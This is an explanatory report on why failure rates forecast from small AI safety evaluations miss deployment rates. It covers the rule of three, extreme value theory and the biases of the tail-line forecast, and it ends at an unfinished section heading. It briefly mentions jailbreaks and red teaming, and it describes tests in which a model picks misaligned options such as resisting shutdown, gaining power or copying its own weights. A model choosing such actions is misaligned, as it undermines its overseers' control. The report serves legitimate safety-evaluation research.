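# Why failure rates forecast from small AI evaluations miss the rates seen in deployment

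## What a small evaluation can and cannot show about rare failures

Before releasing an AI model, a developer wants to know how often and how badly it will fail in use. The usual evidence comes from an evaluation, in which the developer runs the model on a set of inputs and scores the outputs for some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, each input is a piece of text called a prompt or query. The number of inputs in the evaluation set, m, is much smaller than the number the model will receive in use, called the deployment size, n. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. The ratio n/m, written R, can therefore pass a million within a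 day of release.

Some failures are too rare to show up in a small evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that, for one in every hundred million prompts, will probably give in to a forbidden request. A developer who tests a million prompts will most likely never see one of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include roughly a hundred. The difference in the number of prompts is enough to cause this, even if the model and the mix of prompts stay the same. Users may also send kinds of prompts that the developer never tried, which makes matters worse.

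Developers and researchers have responded with forecasts that extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in the evaluation set to inputs nobody has tested. The mathematics comes mostly from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. Finance and insurance use it to model large losses.

### What counting failures can establish

Take the simplest case, in which the model passes every test. Let q be the model's failure rate, the chance that it fails on one try at a randomly chosen input, and suppose that the m test inputs are independent draws from the same population as the deployment inputs. The chance that all m tests come out clean is then (1 − q)^m. At 95% confidence, a clean result excludes every value of q that would have made such a result less than 5% likely, so the boundary is the q that solves

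(1 − q)^m = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives m × log(1 − q) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, log(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/m. With m = 1,000, the exact solution is 0.00299 and the approximation is 0.003. A thousand tests without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about three in a thousand.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The value 3/m is an upper limit on the rate and a poor estimate of the rate itself. Drug regulators nonetheless use it to assign frequencies to some side effects that appear only after a drug reaches the market, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that side effects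 absent from the trials can be assigned frequencies that are too high.

The rule is good enough for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to exclude a harm rate of 1% at this level of confidence, and AdvBench, a public test set of harmful requests, has 520. But those 520 prompts are nearly useless for rates around one in a thousand. Kaur compares a model that fails once in a thousand prompts with one that fails half as often. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to complete the test without a failure, so that result should barely change anyone's belief about which model they have. Even the 1% bound applies only to prompts of the kind in the test set, because they were hand-picked rather than drawn from ordinary traffic.

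An evaluation of m inputs can barely distinguish between failure rates far below 1/m. A model that fails once in a million tries has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand tests, and a model that fails once in a billion has a 99.9999% chance. Over a billion deployment inputs, the first fails about a thousand times and the second about once. If either model passes all thousand tests, the rule of three allows for up to 3n/m deployment failures, or 3R, which is three million here.

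The lowest failure rate that a clean evaluation can rule out falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with earlier models, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, which is very large for a safety evaluation, but they point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the lowest rate they could reliably detect in a sample of about 700,000 was roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a sample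 of that size, because they counted on their audit to catch a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

Reliability research has the same limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), named for a success rate of 99.999%, reports that the small open model gpt-oss-20b produced no failures on four question templates within a budget of 100,000 samples when its answer was a majority vote of eight. Its failure rate on those templates therefore could not be estimated. Even 100,000 independent tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above three in 100,000, which is three times the rate that five nines allows.

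One way around the limit is to search for failures by attacking the model on purpose, which is called red teaming. This finds failures efficiently but gives no rate, because the attacker's prompts do not occur in the proportions of real traffic. Methods for simulating rare events try to keep track of the proportions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start from a defined population of prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe results, generate new prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. They multiply the fractions kept at each step to estimate the probability of the most severe level, in their case extremely long or repetitive outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from a mathematical construction, and they caution against reading the results as deployment rates. Schwarzer and Niekum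 also worry that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Extrapolation avoids provoking them, but it requires a measurement that varies between inputs even when no failure occurs.

### The chance of failure on a single input

A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues define an input's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. The failure rate q is the average of p over all inputs.

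There are two main ways to measure p. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, p can be calculated directly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of those in the text gives p, however small. Jones and colleagues did this in most of their experiments. If the behaviour can be worded in many ways, a researcher has to sample many outputs from the same prompt and take the fraction that show it. Ordinary benchmarks take too few samples for this. They typically try each prompt one to three times, according to Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). If p = 0.01, three independent tries all miss the behaviour 97% of the time, and the prompt then looks the same as one that the model always refuses.

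Elicitation probabilities can reveal differences between models with the same number of test failures. Suppose two models have each passed a thousand single-try tests. For the first, every elicitation probability is below one in a billion. For the second, the hundredth-highest is 0.00005, the tenth-highest 0.001 and the highest 0.02. The second model would still usually pass all thousand tests, but its elicitation probabilities rise about twentyfold each time the inputs become ten times rarer, and a deployment will contain inputs far rarer than one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) that had seemed not to work.

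The extra information is still about the inputs in the evaluation set. Using it to forecast failures on rarer inputs means assuming that the same pattern continues for them. Most of the ways forecasts go wrong involve either that assumption being false or the pattern being estimated inaccurately.

### Three quantities to forecast

"How risky will this deployment be?" has more than one answer, and Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

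- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment inputs. For a set of jailbreak attempts, it is the success rate of the best one.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability lies above some threshold, such as 0.5. It measures how common it is for an input to bring out the behaviour routinely.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each of the n inputs once. If the i-th input has elicitation probability p_i, and the outputs are independent, this is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ denotes the product over all n inputs.

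Suppose a deployment has 10,000 inputs, each with an elicitation probability of 0.0003. The worst-query risk is 0.03%, and the behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold anyone would choose. Yet the aggregate risk is 95%, because the chance that all 10,000 outputs are harmless is only 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. (This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three, since the expected number of failures is 3.) A second deployment, with one input whose elicitation probability is 0.95 and 9,999 that never cause a failure, has the same aggregate risk, but its worst-query risk is also 95%. Fixing that one input would remove the risk from the second deployment, while the first has no particular input to fix. Jones and colleagues found cases like the first in their own data, where aggregate risk was high although no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

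The product formula holds only if the outputs are independent. Broadwater cautions that repeated outputs of a deployed system may be correlated, for instance because of a temporary fault in the service, and that error bars calculated as if they were independent may then be too narrow.

### How to describe a tail

All three quantities depend on the upper tail, the small share of inputs with the highest risk. Forecasters usually work with a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the model comes to failing on an input. For elicitation probabilities, the score is −log(−log p), which keeps the inputs in the same order, spreads out the probabilities near zero, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A score can also come from something other than a probability. For an agent that must cross a grid without stepping on traps, Schwarzer and Niekum use expected regret, the amount by which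 the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

The survival function S(s) is the fraction of inputs whose risk score is above s. The depth of a score s is −log S(s), using the natural logarithm, so equal increases in depth make inputs rarer by the same factor. A one-in-a-thousand input is at depth 6.9, a one-in-a-million input at 13.8 and a one-in-a-billion input at 20.7. Conversely, the tail quantile Q(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, so its depth is log n.

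The highest of m evaluation scores lies near depth log m and the highest of n deployment scores near log n, so a forecast has to extend about log R deeper than the evaluation. With a thousand test inputs and a billion deployment inputs, the evaluation covers roughly the first third of the depth reached in deployment. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the highest evaluation scores and extend it over the rest, which this report calls the tail-line forecast.

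The forecast of the highest score among n deployment inputs is Q(n), the score that one input in n exceeds on average. Q(n) is fixed, but the actual highest score depends on which inputs arrive. Even if a developer knew Q(n) exactly, at least one of n independent inputs would exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% when n is large. Q also gives the behaviour frequency: if Q(n′) equals the chosen threshold, one input in n′ scores above that threshold on average.

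How scores grow with depth depends on the type of tail. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) describes the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem as a central result of extreme value theory. Under this theorem, if the highest value in a sample, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that distribution is one of three types.

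The Gumbel type covers exponential-like tails. In the exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in rarity adds the same amount to the score. The normal distribution also belongs to this type, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Heavier tails, where the probability of exceeding a score falls as a power of that score, belong to the Fréchet type. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, often used to model wealth, in which each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the score by a constant. Weibull-type tails have a maximum score, as with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

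| Score exceeded by | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (S = 1/s²) | Even between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one input in 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 0.99 |
| one in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| one in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |

The type of tail depends on the scale of the score as well as on the model. For example, taking the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed score turns its power-law tail into an exponential one.

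### What it means for a forecast to be biased

A forecast over-predicts when the risk it gives is higher than the one that occurs, and under-predicts when it is lower. Under-prediction is more dangerous because it can lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems. Any single forecast will miss in either direction by chance. Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction across many evaluation sets and deployments, and researchers use the word in three senses.

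A forecast can be biased in three senses, and it may be biased in one but not another. In the most common sense, a forecast is biased if its mean error is not zero. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse the tail-line forecast this way, averaging the forecast score minus the highest score that occurs. Jones and colleagues instead count how often forecasts are too low, and call them biased if that is not half the time. By that standard, their own forecasts of worst-query risk are biased high, because they were too low only 34% of the time. The third sense applies to forecasts that give a bound and state how often outcomes will be worse, for example one time in a hundred. Such a bound is biased if outcomes exceed it more often than stated.

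## How a line through the highest scores becomes a forecast

Jones and colleagues' method takes one elicitation probability for each input in the evaluation set and produces a forecast for the riskiest input in deployment. All logarithms are natural.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m inputs.
2. Convert each p to a risk score, s = −log(−log p).
3. Keep the ten highest scores.
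4. Estimate how rare each of the ten is. The i-th highest of m scores gets a survival value of i/(m + 1), its plotting position. With 1,000 inputs, the highest score therefore counts as one that about one input in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest as one that about one in 100 reaches.
5. Fit a straight line, log S = a × s + b, to the ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
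6. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The original paper prints −b here instead of +b, which is a slip.)
7. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The result is the forecast of worst-query risk. The paper does not give the plotting position, but Schwarzer and Niekum recovered it from the points in one of its graphs. They also note that the direction of the regression affects the forecast. Step 5 predicts log survival from the score. Predicting the score from log survival would give a line that climbs more slowly with depth, and so lower forecasts for inputs rarer than any in the evaluation set.

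The same line gives the other two quantities. Behaviour frequency is the line's survival value at the chosen threshold. Aggregate risk requires simulating n inputs, each with a randomly drawn rank. If the rank falls in the rarest 1/m of inputs, p comes from the line; otherwise, it comes from the evaluation set. The product formula then combines the n values of p.

### A worked example

Writing c for −1/a, which is positive, step 6 becomes Q(n) = c × (log n + b). Since −log p = exp(−Q(n)), it follows that

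−log p = C × n^(−c), where C = exp(−cb).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(−c). That factor doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, so an example can use base 10.

Suppose the one-in-100 input has p = 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 input has p = 10^−4. Then −log10 p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, and the forecast multiplies it by 2/3 again for every further tenfold increase in rarity.

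| Input | −log10 p | Risk score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100 (measured) | 6 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| one in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| one in 10,000 | 2.67 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| one in 100,000 | 1.78 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| one in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The score rises by 0.41 at each step, so the points lie on a straight line. A developer who had seen no prompt work more than once in 10,000 tries would forecast that the best of 100,000 prompts works about once in 60 tries. On the same line, p reaches 0.5 at about one input in 2.4 billion, which is the behaviour frequency at that threshold.

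The example also shows why the score uses two logarithms. Between the two measured inputs, p rises a hundredfold. A straight line through log p would repeat that rise at every step, giving p = 1 for the one-in-100,000 input and an impossible p = 100 for the one-in-a-million input. With the second logarithm, p can approach 1 but never pass it.

Small differences in the measured scores become large differences in the forecast. If the one-in-1,000 input had p = 10^−3.5 instead, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 input would be 0.064, and with p = 10^−4.5 it would be 0.003. A tenfold difference in one measurement thus becomes a 22-fold difference in the forecast. Fitting ten points rather than two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it among the method's limitations.

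### Why the tail might be straight

The paper's first reason for expecting a straight line is an analogy with training. As developers train language models with more computing power, the log of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of the computing power. The loss is a negative log probability, like −log p. Choosing the best of n random prompts is a crude form of optimisation, in which more prompts take the place of more training steps. If −log p for the best prompt falls as the loss does, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Random search differs from training, however, and Jones and colleagues offer the analogy only as intuition.

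The second reason comes from extreme value theory. Suppose that the highest of n scores follows a Gumbel distribution, so that the probability that it is at most x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. The highest score is at most x only if all n scores are, which has probability (1 − S(x))^n, or about exp(−n × S(x)) when S(x) is small. Equating the two expressions and taking logarithms gives

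log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log n.

For a given n, this is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The individual scores don't need to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum does.

However, μ and β apply to a single sample size, n. For an exponential tail, β is the same at every n, so the line stays straight. For normally distributed scores, whose maximum also tends to a Gumbel distribution, β shrinks slowly as n grows, so the line bends. The theory therefore supports a nearly straight line at sample sizes close to that of the evaluation set, but it does not guarantee that the same line holds at the scale of deployment.

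Other fields often estimate the tail's shape from the data. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, modelled large Danish fire insurance losses with the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far losses exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter, ξ, is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with a maximum. The tail-line forecast in effect fixes ξ at zero. With ten scores there is little alternative, because the standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k scores above the threshold. For k = 10 and ξ = 0 that is about 0.3, which is far too large to tell a straight tail from a curved one.

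Some evidence from larger samples suggests that fixing ξ at zero is reasonable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, collected replies from four open models to 30,000 prompts each and had a classifier rate each reply's toxicity. After Zhou converted the ratings from probabilities to log odds, the estimates of ξ for the top 1% lay between −0.18 and 0.00. Two were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other two were slightly negative. On the original probability scale, the top 5% had seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2, but this was an artefact of the scale stopping at 1. Zhou's ratings measure the toxicity of a single reply rather than an elicitation probability, so they support the tail line only indirectly.

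### Tests on harmful requests

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 prompts meant to extract one fact. They discarded prompts that already contained the key word of the answer and ran the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

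For most tests, p was the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence containing the fact. For behaviour frequency, p was the probability of the key word alone, given that the model had already produced the start of the sentence. This probability is much higher, and is the relevant one if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

To simulate a release, the researchers used m prompts (100 to 1,000) as the evaluation set and n different prompts (10,000 to 90,000) as the deployment. They repeated this with as many non-overlapping pairs of sets as the 100,000 prompts allowed. Nine pairs fit when m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, but only one fits when n is 50,000 or more, so the results for the largest deployments come from the fewest trials.

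As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all m scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal, and calculated the highest score to expect among n inputs. The table gives the average absolute error of both methods in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. It also includes a second set of tests, on misaligned choices, described later.

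| Test | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful requests: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful requests: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The probabilities were tiny, however, and the average difference between forecast and actual p was below 0.02.

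When m rose from 100 to 1,000, the tail line's average error fell by about 0.7, while the log-normal fit's fell by less than 0.1. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the two methods were about equally accurate (2.15 and 2.10). The ten highest scores are the top tenth of the evaluation set when m = 100, which may not be far enough into the tail for them to lie close to a straight line. When m = 1,000, they are the top hundredth. In the most favourable comparison Jones and colleagues single out, from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

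For behaviour frequency, they drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance and made forecasts only for thresholds that fewer than one prompt in m exceeded, where an ordinary evaluation would probably find nothing. The tail line's error was less than a quarter of the log-normal fit's. For aggregate risk, they extended the deployment to 500,000 inputs by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, and the tail line again had about half the error.

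*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers used a fixed sentence as a stand-in, though it is a narrow target, because sampling many outputs from every prompt takes a lot of compute. The paper's method reduces the compute needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, which makes it possible to estimate a p of around one in 10,000 from about 500 samples.

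Jones and colleagues ran one smaller test with ordinary sampling. They sampled at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. In some trials, prompts that produced the key word more than half the time appeared in the deployment set but not in the evaluation set. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those trials.

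### Tests on misaligned choices

The second set of tests measured how often a model chooses misaligned actions when no attacker is involved. Developers usually adapt a language model to a job with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message, and some system prompts may make bad behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. In these tests, the input is the system prompt, and p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned action.

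The error in worst-query risk was 0.06 powers of ten, far smaller than for harmful requests. But a developer needs a forecast mainly when no system prompt in the evaluation set has yet made the misaligned action the likelier choice. In those cases the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit, a much narrower relative lead. When the researchers averaged p over ten questions, or used similar summaries, the two methods did about equally well. For behaviour frequency, the tail line was still far more accurate. It was off by a factor of about 11, while the log-normal fit was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

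Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### Which way the forecasts missed

The two methods erred in opposite directions. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would under-predict worst-query risk about 63% of the time. For harmful requests, the log-normal fit under-predicted it 72% of the time and the tail line 34%, and the log-normal fit's under-predictions tended to be larger. For single questions about misaligned actions, the figures were roughly 90% and 24%.

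Over-prediction became more common as the extrapolation grew longer. For questions about misaligned actions, the tail line's forecast was too low 35% of the time when the deployment was ten times the size of the evaluation set, and 17% of the time when it was 900 times the size.

The same tendency appeared in a test of whether forecasts can help red-teamers decide how to spend their budget. The red-teamer could have Claude 3.5 Haiku write the attack prompts, or pay 10 to 100 times as much per prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model identified the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.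 Because the same budget buys many more prompts from Haiku, its forecast has to extrapolate further, so this error would tilt the choice towards Haiku.

Part of the over-prediction comes from how the line is fitted, and Schwarzer and Niekum later proved that this part occurs even when the tail is perfectly straight.

### Why fitting the whole distribution does worse

The lowest 990 of 1,000 scores largely determine a fitted normal distribution's two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation. Those scores come from inputs that the model handles safely, and they may be only weakly related to how quickly risk grows among the worst inputs. A normal distribution also has a thinner tail than an exponential distribution, so if the true tail is exponential, the fit underestimates the probability of extreme scores by a factor that grows with the score.

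Scores from a Gumbel distribution with μ = 0 and β = 1 make a convenient example, because most of them form a lopsided bell while the upper tail is almost exactly straight. One input in 1,000 scores above 6.9, and one in 100,000 scores above 11.5. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the corresponding thresholds are 4.5 and 6.0.

The error is much larger for behaviour frequency. The same normal distribution puts the probability of a score above 6.9 at about one in 2.5 million, but the true probability is one in 1,000. This explains why the log-normal fit was only moderately worse than the tail line at forecasting worst-query risk, while its forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically thousands of times too low or too high.

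Fitting only the highest scores makes the forecast depend on ten inputs that happened to be in the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues measured the effect by averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from all their random evaluation sets for harmful requests. Averaging halved the tail line's error, from 0.80 to 0.38, but lowered the log-normal fit's error only from 3.7 to 3.5. Much of the tail line's error was therefore scatter between evaluation sets, while nearly all of the log-normal fit's error was systematic. A developer with a single evaluation set cannot average the scatter away, but can reduce it by using a larger set. More data would not correct the log-normal fit's systematic error.

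### What the forecast takes for granted

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the tail-line forecast. One is that the tail stays straight to the depth of deployment. Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. They may not have intended it, but the comparison also shows how this assumption can fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above it don't reveal it.

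The other assumption is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. Even a random sample of real traffic can miss a rare kind of prompt that later turns up in deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, it was too low for all eleven models.

The tests by Jones and colleagues were a weak check on the second assumption. In the main tests on harmful requests, one model wrote all the prompts about a substance from one set of instructions, and the system prompts came from a regular grid of fields and tones. Such collections probably contain fewer rare kinds of input than real traffic does. In every test, the inputs that stood in for deployment were a held-back part of the same collection, so the mix of inputs never changed.

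They did not test what happens when it does change, or when attackers study a model and adapt their prompts to it. They suggest drawing evaluation sets from past traffic or small trial releases, and updating the forecast during deployment, which would let a developer notice some changes as they happen. They also recommend adding uncertainty estimates, since the method gives a single number.

Jones and colleagues also did not test extrapolation over the distances a large release would require. Their deployments were at most 900 times the size of the evaluation set, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would mean running billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 evaluation inputs to a billion in deployment means extending the line by 13.8 units of depth, about twice the 6.8 units of their longest test. They expect the method to extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation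 on a logarithmic plot, but their forecasts already drifted upwards over the shorter distance.

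## Why the forecast errs even when the tail is perfectly straight

The upward drift that Jones and colleagues saw at longer extrapolations has at least one cause that would affect any model. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the tail-line forecast into parts:

forecast error = rank error + curvature error − missing-kind error + remainder.

The curvature error arises when the tail bends away from the fitted line. The missing-kind error arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. It has a minus sign because it can only make the forecast lower than the outcome. The remainder is small when the tail is nearly straight. If the tail is exactly straight and no kind of input is missing, only the rank error is left.

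The rank error is proportional to the slope of the tail, which is the rise in risk score per unit of depth. Divided by this slope, the error has the same distribution for every model if the scores are continuous and the evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same population. A developer can therefore calculate the likely size of this error in slope units from m, n and the number of fitted scores k, before testing anything.

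### Nobody knows how rare the highest score is

To fit the line, a forecaster has to estimate how rare each of the highest evaluation scores is, but the evaluation shows only their order. The highest of 1,000 scores might be one that 1 in 500 inputs would reach or, by chance, one that only 1 in 10,000 would reach, and the forecaster can't tell which from the data.

The rank of a top score gives only a rough estimate of how rare it is. *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events* (Mackay and Jonathan, 2021) derives the distribution of the true rarity of each ranked observation. By its formula, there is a 90% chance that the true rarity of the highest of 1,000 scores is between one in 334 and about one in 19,500, a nearly sixtyfold range. A larger evaluation set shifts this range toward rarer inputs but doesn't narrow it. The range for the highest of a million scores is also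 nearly sixtyfold.

The distribution is the same for every model because it depends only on the scores' ranks. However the scores are distributed, the survival value of a randomly chosen input's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its depth follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

Suppose m light bulbs have exponentially distributed lifetimes with a mean of one year. Depths follow the same distribution, so the average depth of each ranked score, counting from the lowest, equals the average time in years of the matching bulb failure. The first failure comes after 1/m of a year on average, the second 1/(m − 1) of a year later, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one more year. The highest of m scores therefore has a mean depth of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is the m-th harmonic number, H_m. For large m, H_m is about log m + 0.58, where 0.58 is Euler's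 constant, rounded.

The tail-line forecast instead places the highest score at depth log(m + 1). Its plotting position, 1/(m + 1), is the correct average of the survival value, but because the logarithm is curved, the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. The highest score is occasionally extremely rare, which barely changes the average survival value but adds a lot to the average depth. The table compares the depths for an evaluation set of 1,000. Its last column uses Gringorten's 1963 formula, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12).

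| Rank of score | Depth from i/(m + 1) | True mean depth | Depth from Gringorten's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.91 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 6.49 | 6.46 |
| 3 | 5.81 | 5.99 | 5.97 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.66 | 4.65 |

### Four sources of bias

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the average rank error into four effects, which they call level, spacing, inversion and read-off. They calculate each effect for one of their experiments, in which a language model has to keep a password secret. In that experiment, k = 10, m = 44 and n = 891, so R is about 20.

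| Effect | Average contribution, in slope units |
|---|---|
| Level | +0.15 |
| Spacing | +0.93 |
| Inversion | +0.50 |
| Read-off | −0.58 |
| Total | +1.00 |

The forecast places all ten scores at too shallow a depth, which makes each score look more common than it is. The line therefore assigns too high a score to every depth. The depths are too shallow by 0.15 on average, but the shortfall is large only for the top few scores.

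The formula i/(m + 1) places the highest scores too close together in depth. The top two are one unit apart on average, but the formula places them only log 2, or 0.69, apart. The second and third should be 0.5 apart and are placed 0.41 apart. By the ninth and tenth, the difference has nearly vanished. Because the scores rise by the right amount over too short a distance, the fitted line is about 21% too steep on average. The resulting error grows with distance from the average position of the ten scores, where the line pivots. The forecaster reads the line 4.5 units deeper than that, so the forecast is too high by the equivalent of about 0.93 units of depth.

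Jones and colleagues fit a line that predicts log survival from the score, then invert it to solve for the score. Ordinary least squares fits a flatter line when the points are more scattered, and a line that is too flat becomes too steep when the axes are swapped. The inverted line is steeper than the line from regressing score on depth by a factor of 1/r², where r is the correlation between the scores and their assigned depths. If r² is 0.9, the inverted line is 11% steeper. With only two points, r² is always 1 and the inversion has no effect, but with three or more it always raises the forecast.

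**Read-off.** The highest of n deployment scores has a mean depth of about log n + 0.58, for the same reason as in the evaluation set. The forecaster reads the line at log n, which is about 0.58 too shallow. This is the only one of the four effects that lowers the forecast.

The total of +1.00 means that the average forecast for 891 prompts equals the highest score to be expected among about 2,400.

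### How the error grows with the size of the deployment

When m is large and k = 10, the average rank error in slope units is

0.318 × log R + 0.061.

On average, the line is too steep by 0.318, of which 0.207 comes from spacing and 0.111 from inversion. The further the line extends, the more this excess raises the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the formula by running the forecast a million times on exponentially distributed scores, whose tail is exactly straight. The simulated averages were within about 0.005 of the formula's values.

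| R | Average error, in slope units | The average forecast equals the expected worst case of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.793 | 2.2 × n inputs |
| 100 | 1.525 | 4.6 × n inputs |
| 1,000 | 2.257 | 9.6 × n inputs |

With a thousand evaluation inputs and a billion in deployment, the same formula gives 4.5 slope units, which corresponds to the worst case of about 86 billion inputs.

The effect on the elicitation probability depends on the slope. In the earlier worked example, the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in rarity, or 0.176 for each unit of depth. At R = 100, the average error therefore adds 0.27 to the score, enough to raise a forecast of about 1.7% to about 4.4%. This error is measured against the expected highest score among n inputs, which is 0.58 units of depth beyond the one-in-n score, Q(n). Relative to Q(n), the average forecast is 2.10 units too high. If the true elicitation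 probability of the one-in-100,000 input is 1.7%, the average forecast score corresponds to 5.9%.

The formula matches the direction of the drift in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. As R rose from 10 to 900, their forecasts for misaligned actions were too low half as often, and the average rank error grows from 0.8 to 2.2 slope units over the same range. Real tails also bend, so the rank error may not explain the whole change.

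Fitting more scores can change the sign of the average error. Lower-ranked scores are close to their correct depths, so including more of them weakens the three upward effects, while the read-off effect stays near −0.58. The forecast is too high on average at every R above 1 when 17 or fewer scores are fitted, but too low on average at R = 10 when 79 are fitted.

Over-prediction adds a safety margin whose size nobody chose. A developer who raises k from 10 to 80 to get a steadier line also removes that margin, perhaps without knowing it was there. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend making the forecast accurate first and then adding a margin on purpose.

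### An old dispute about flood records

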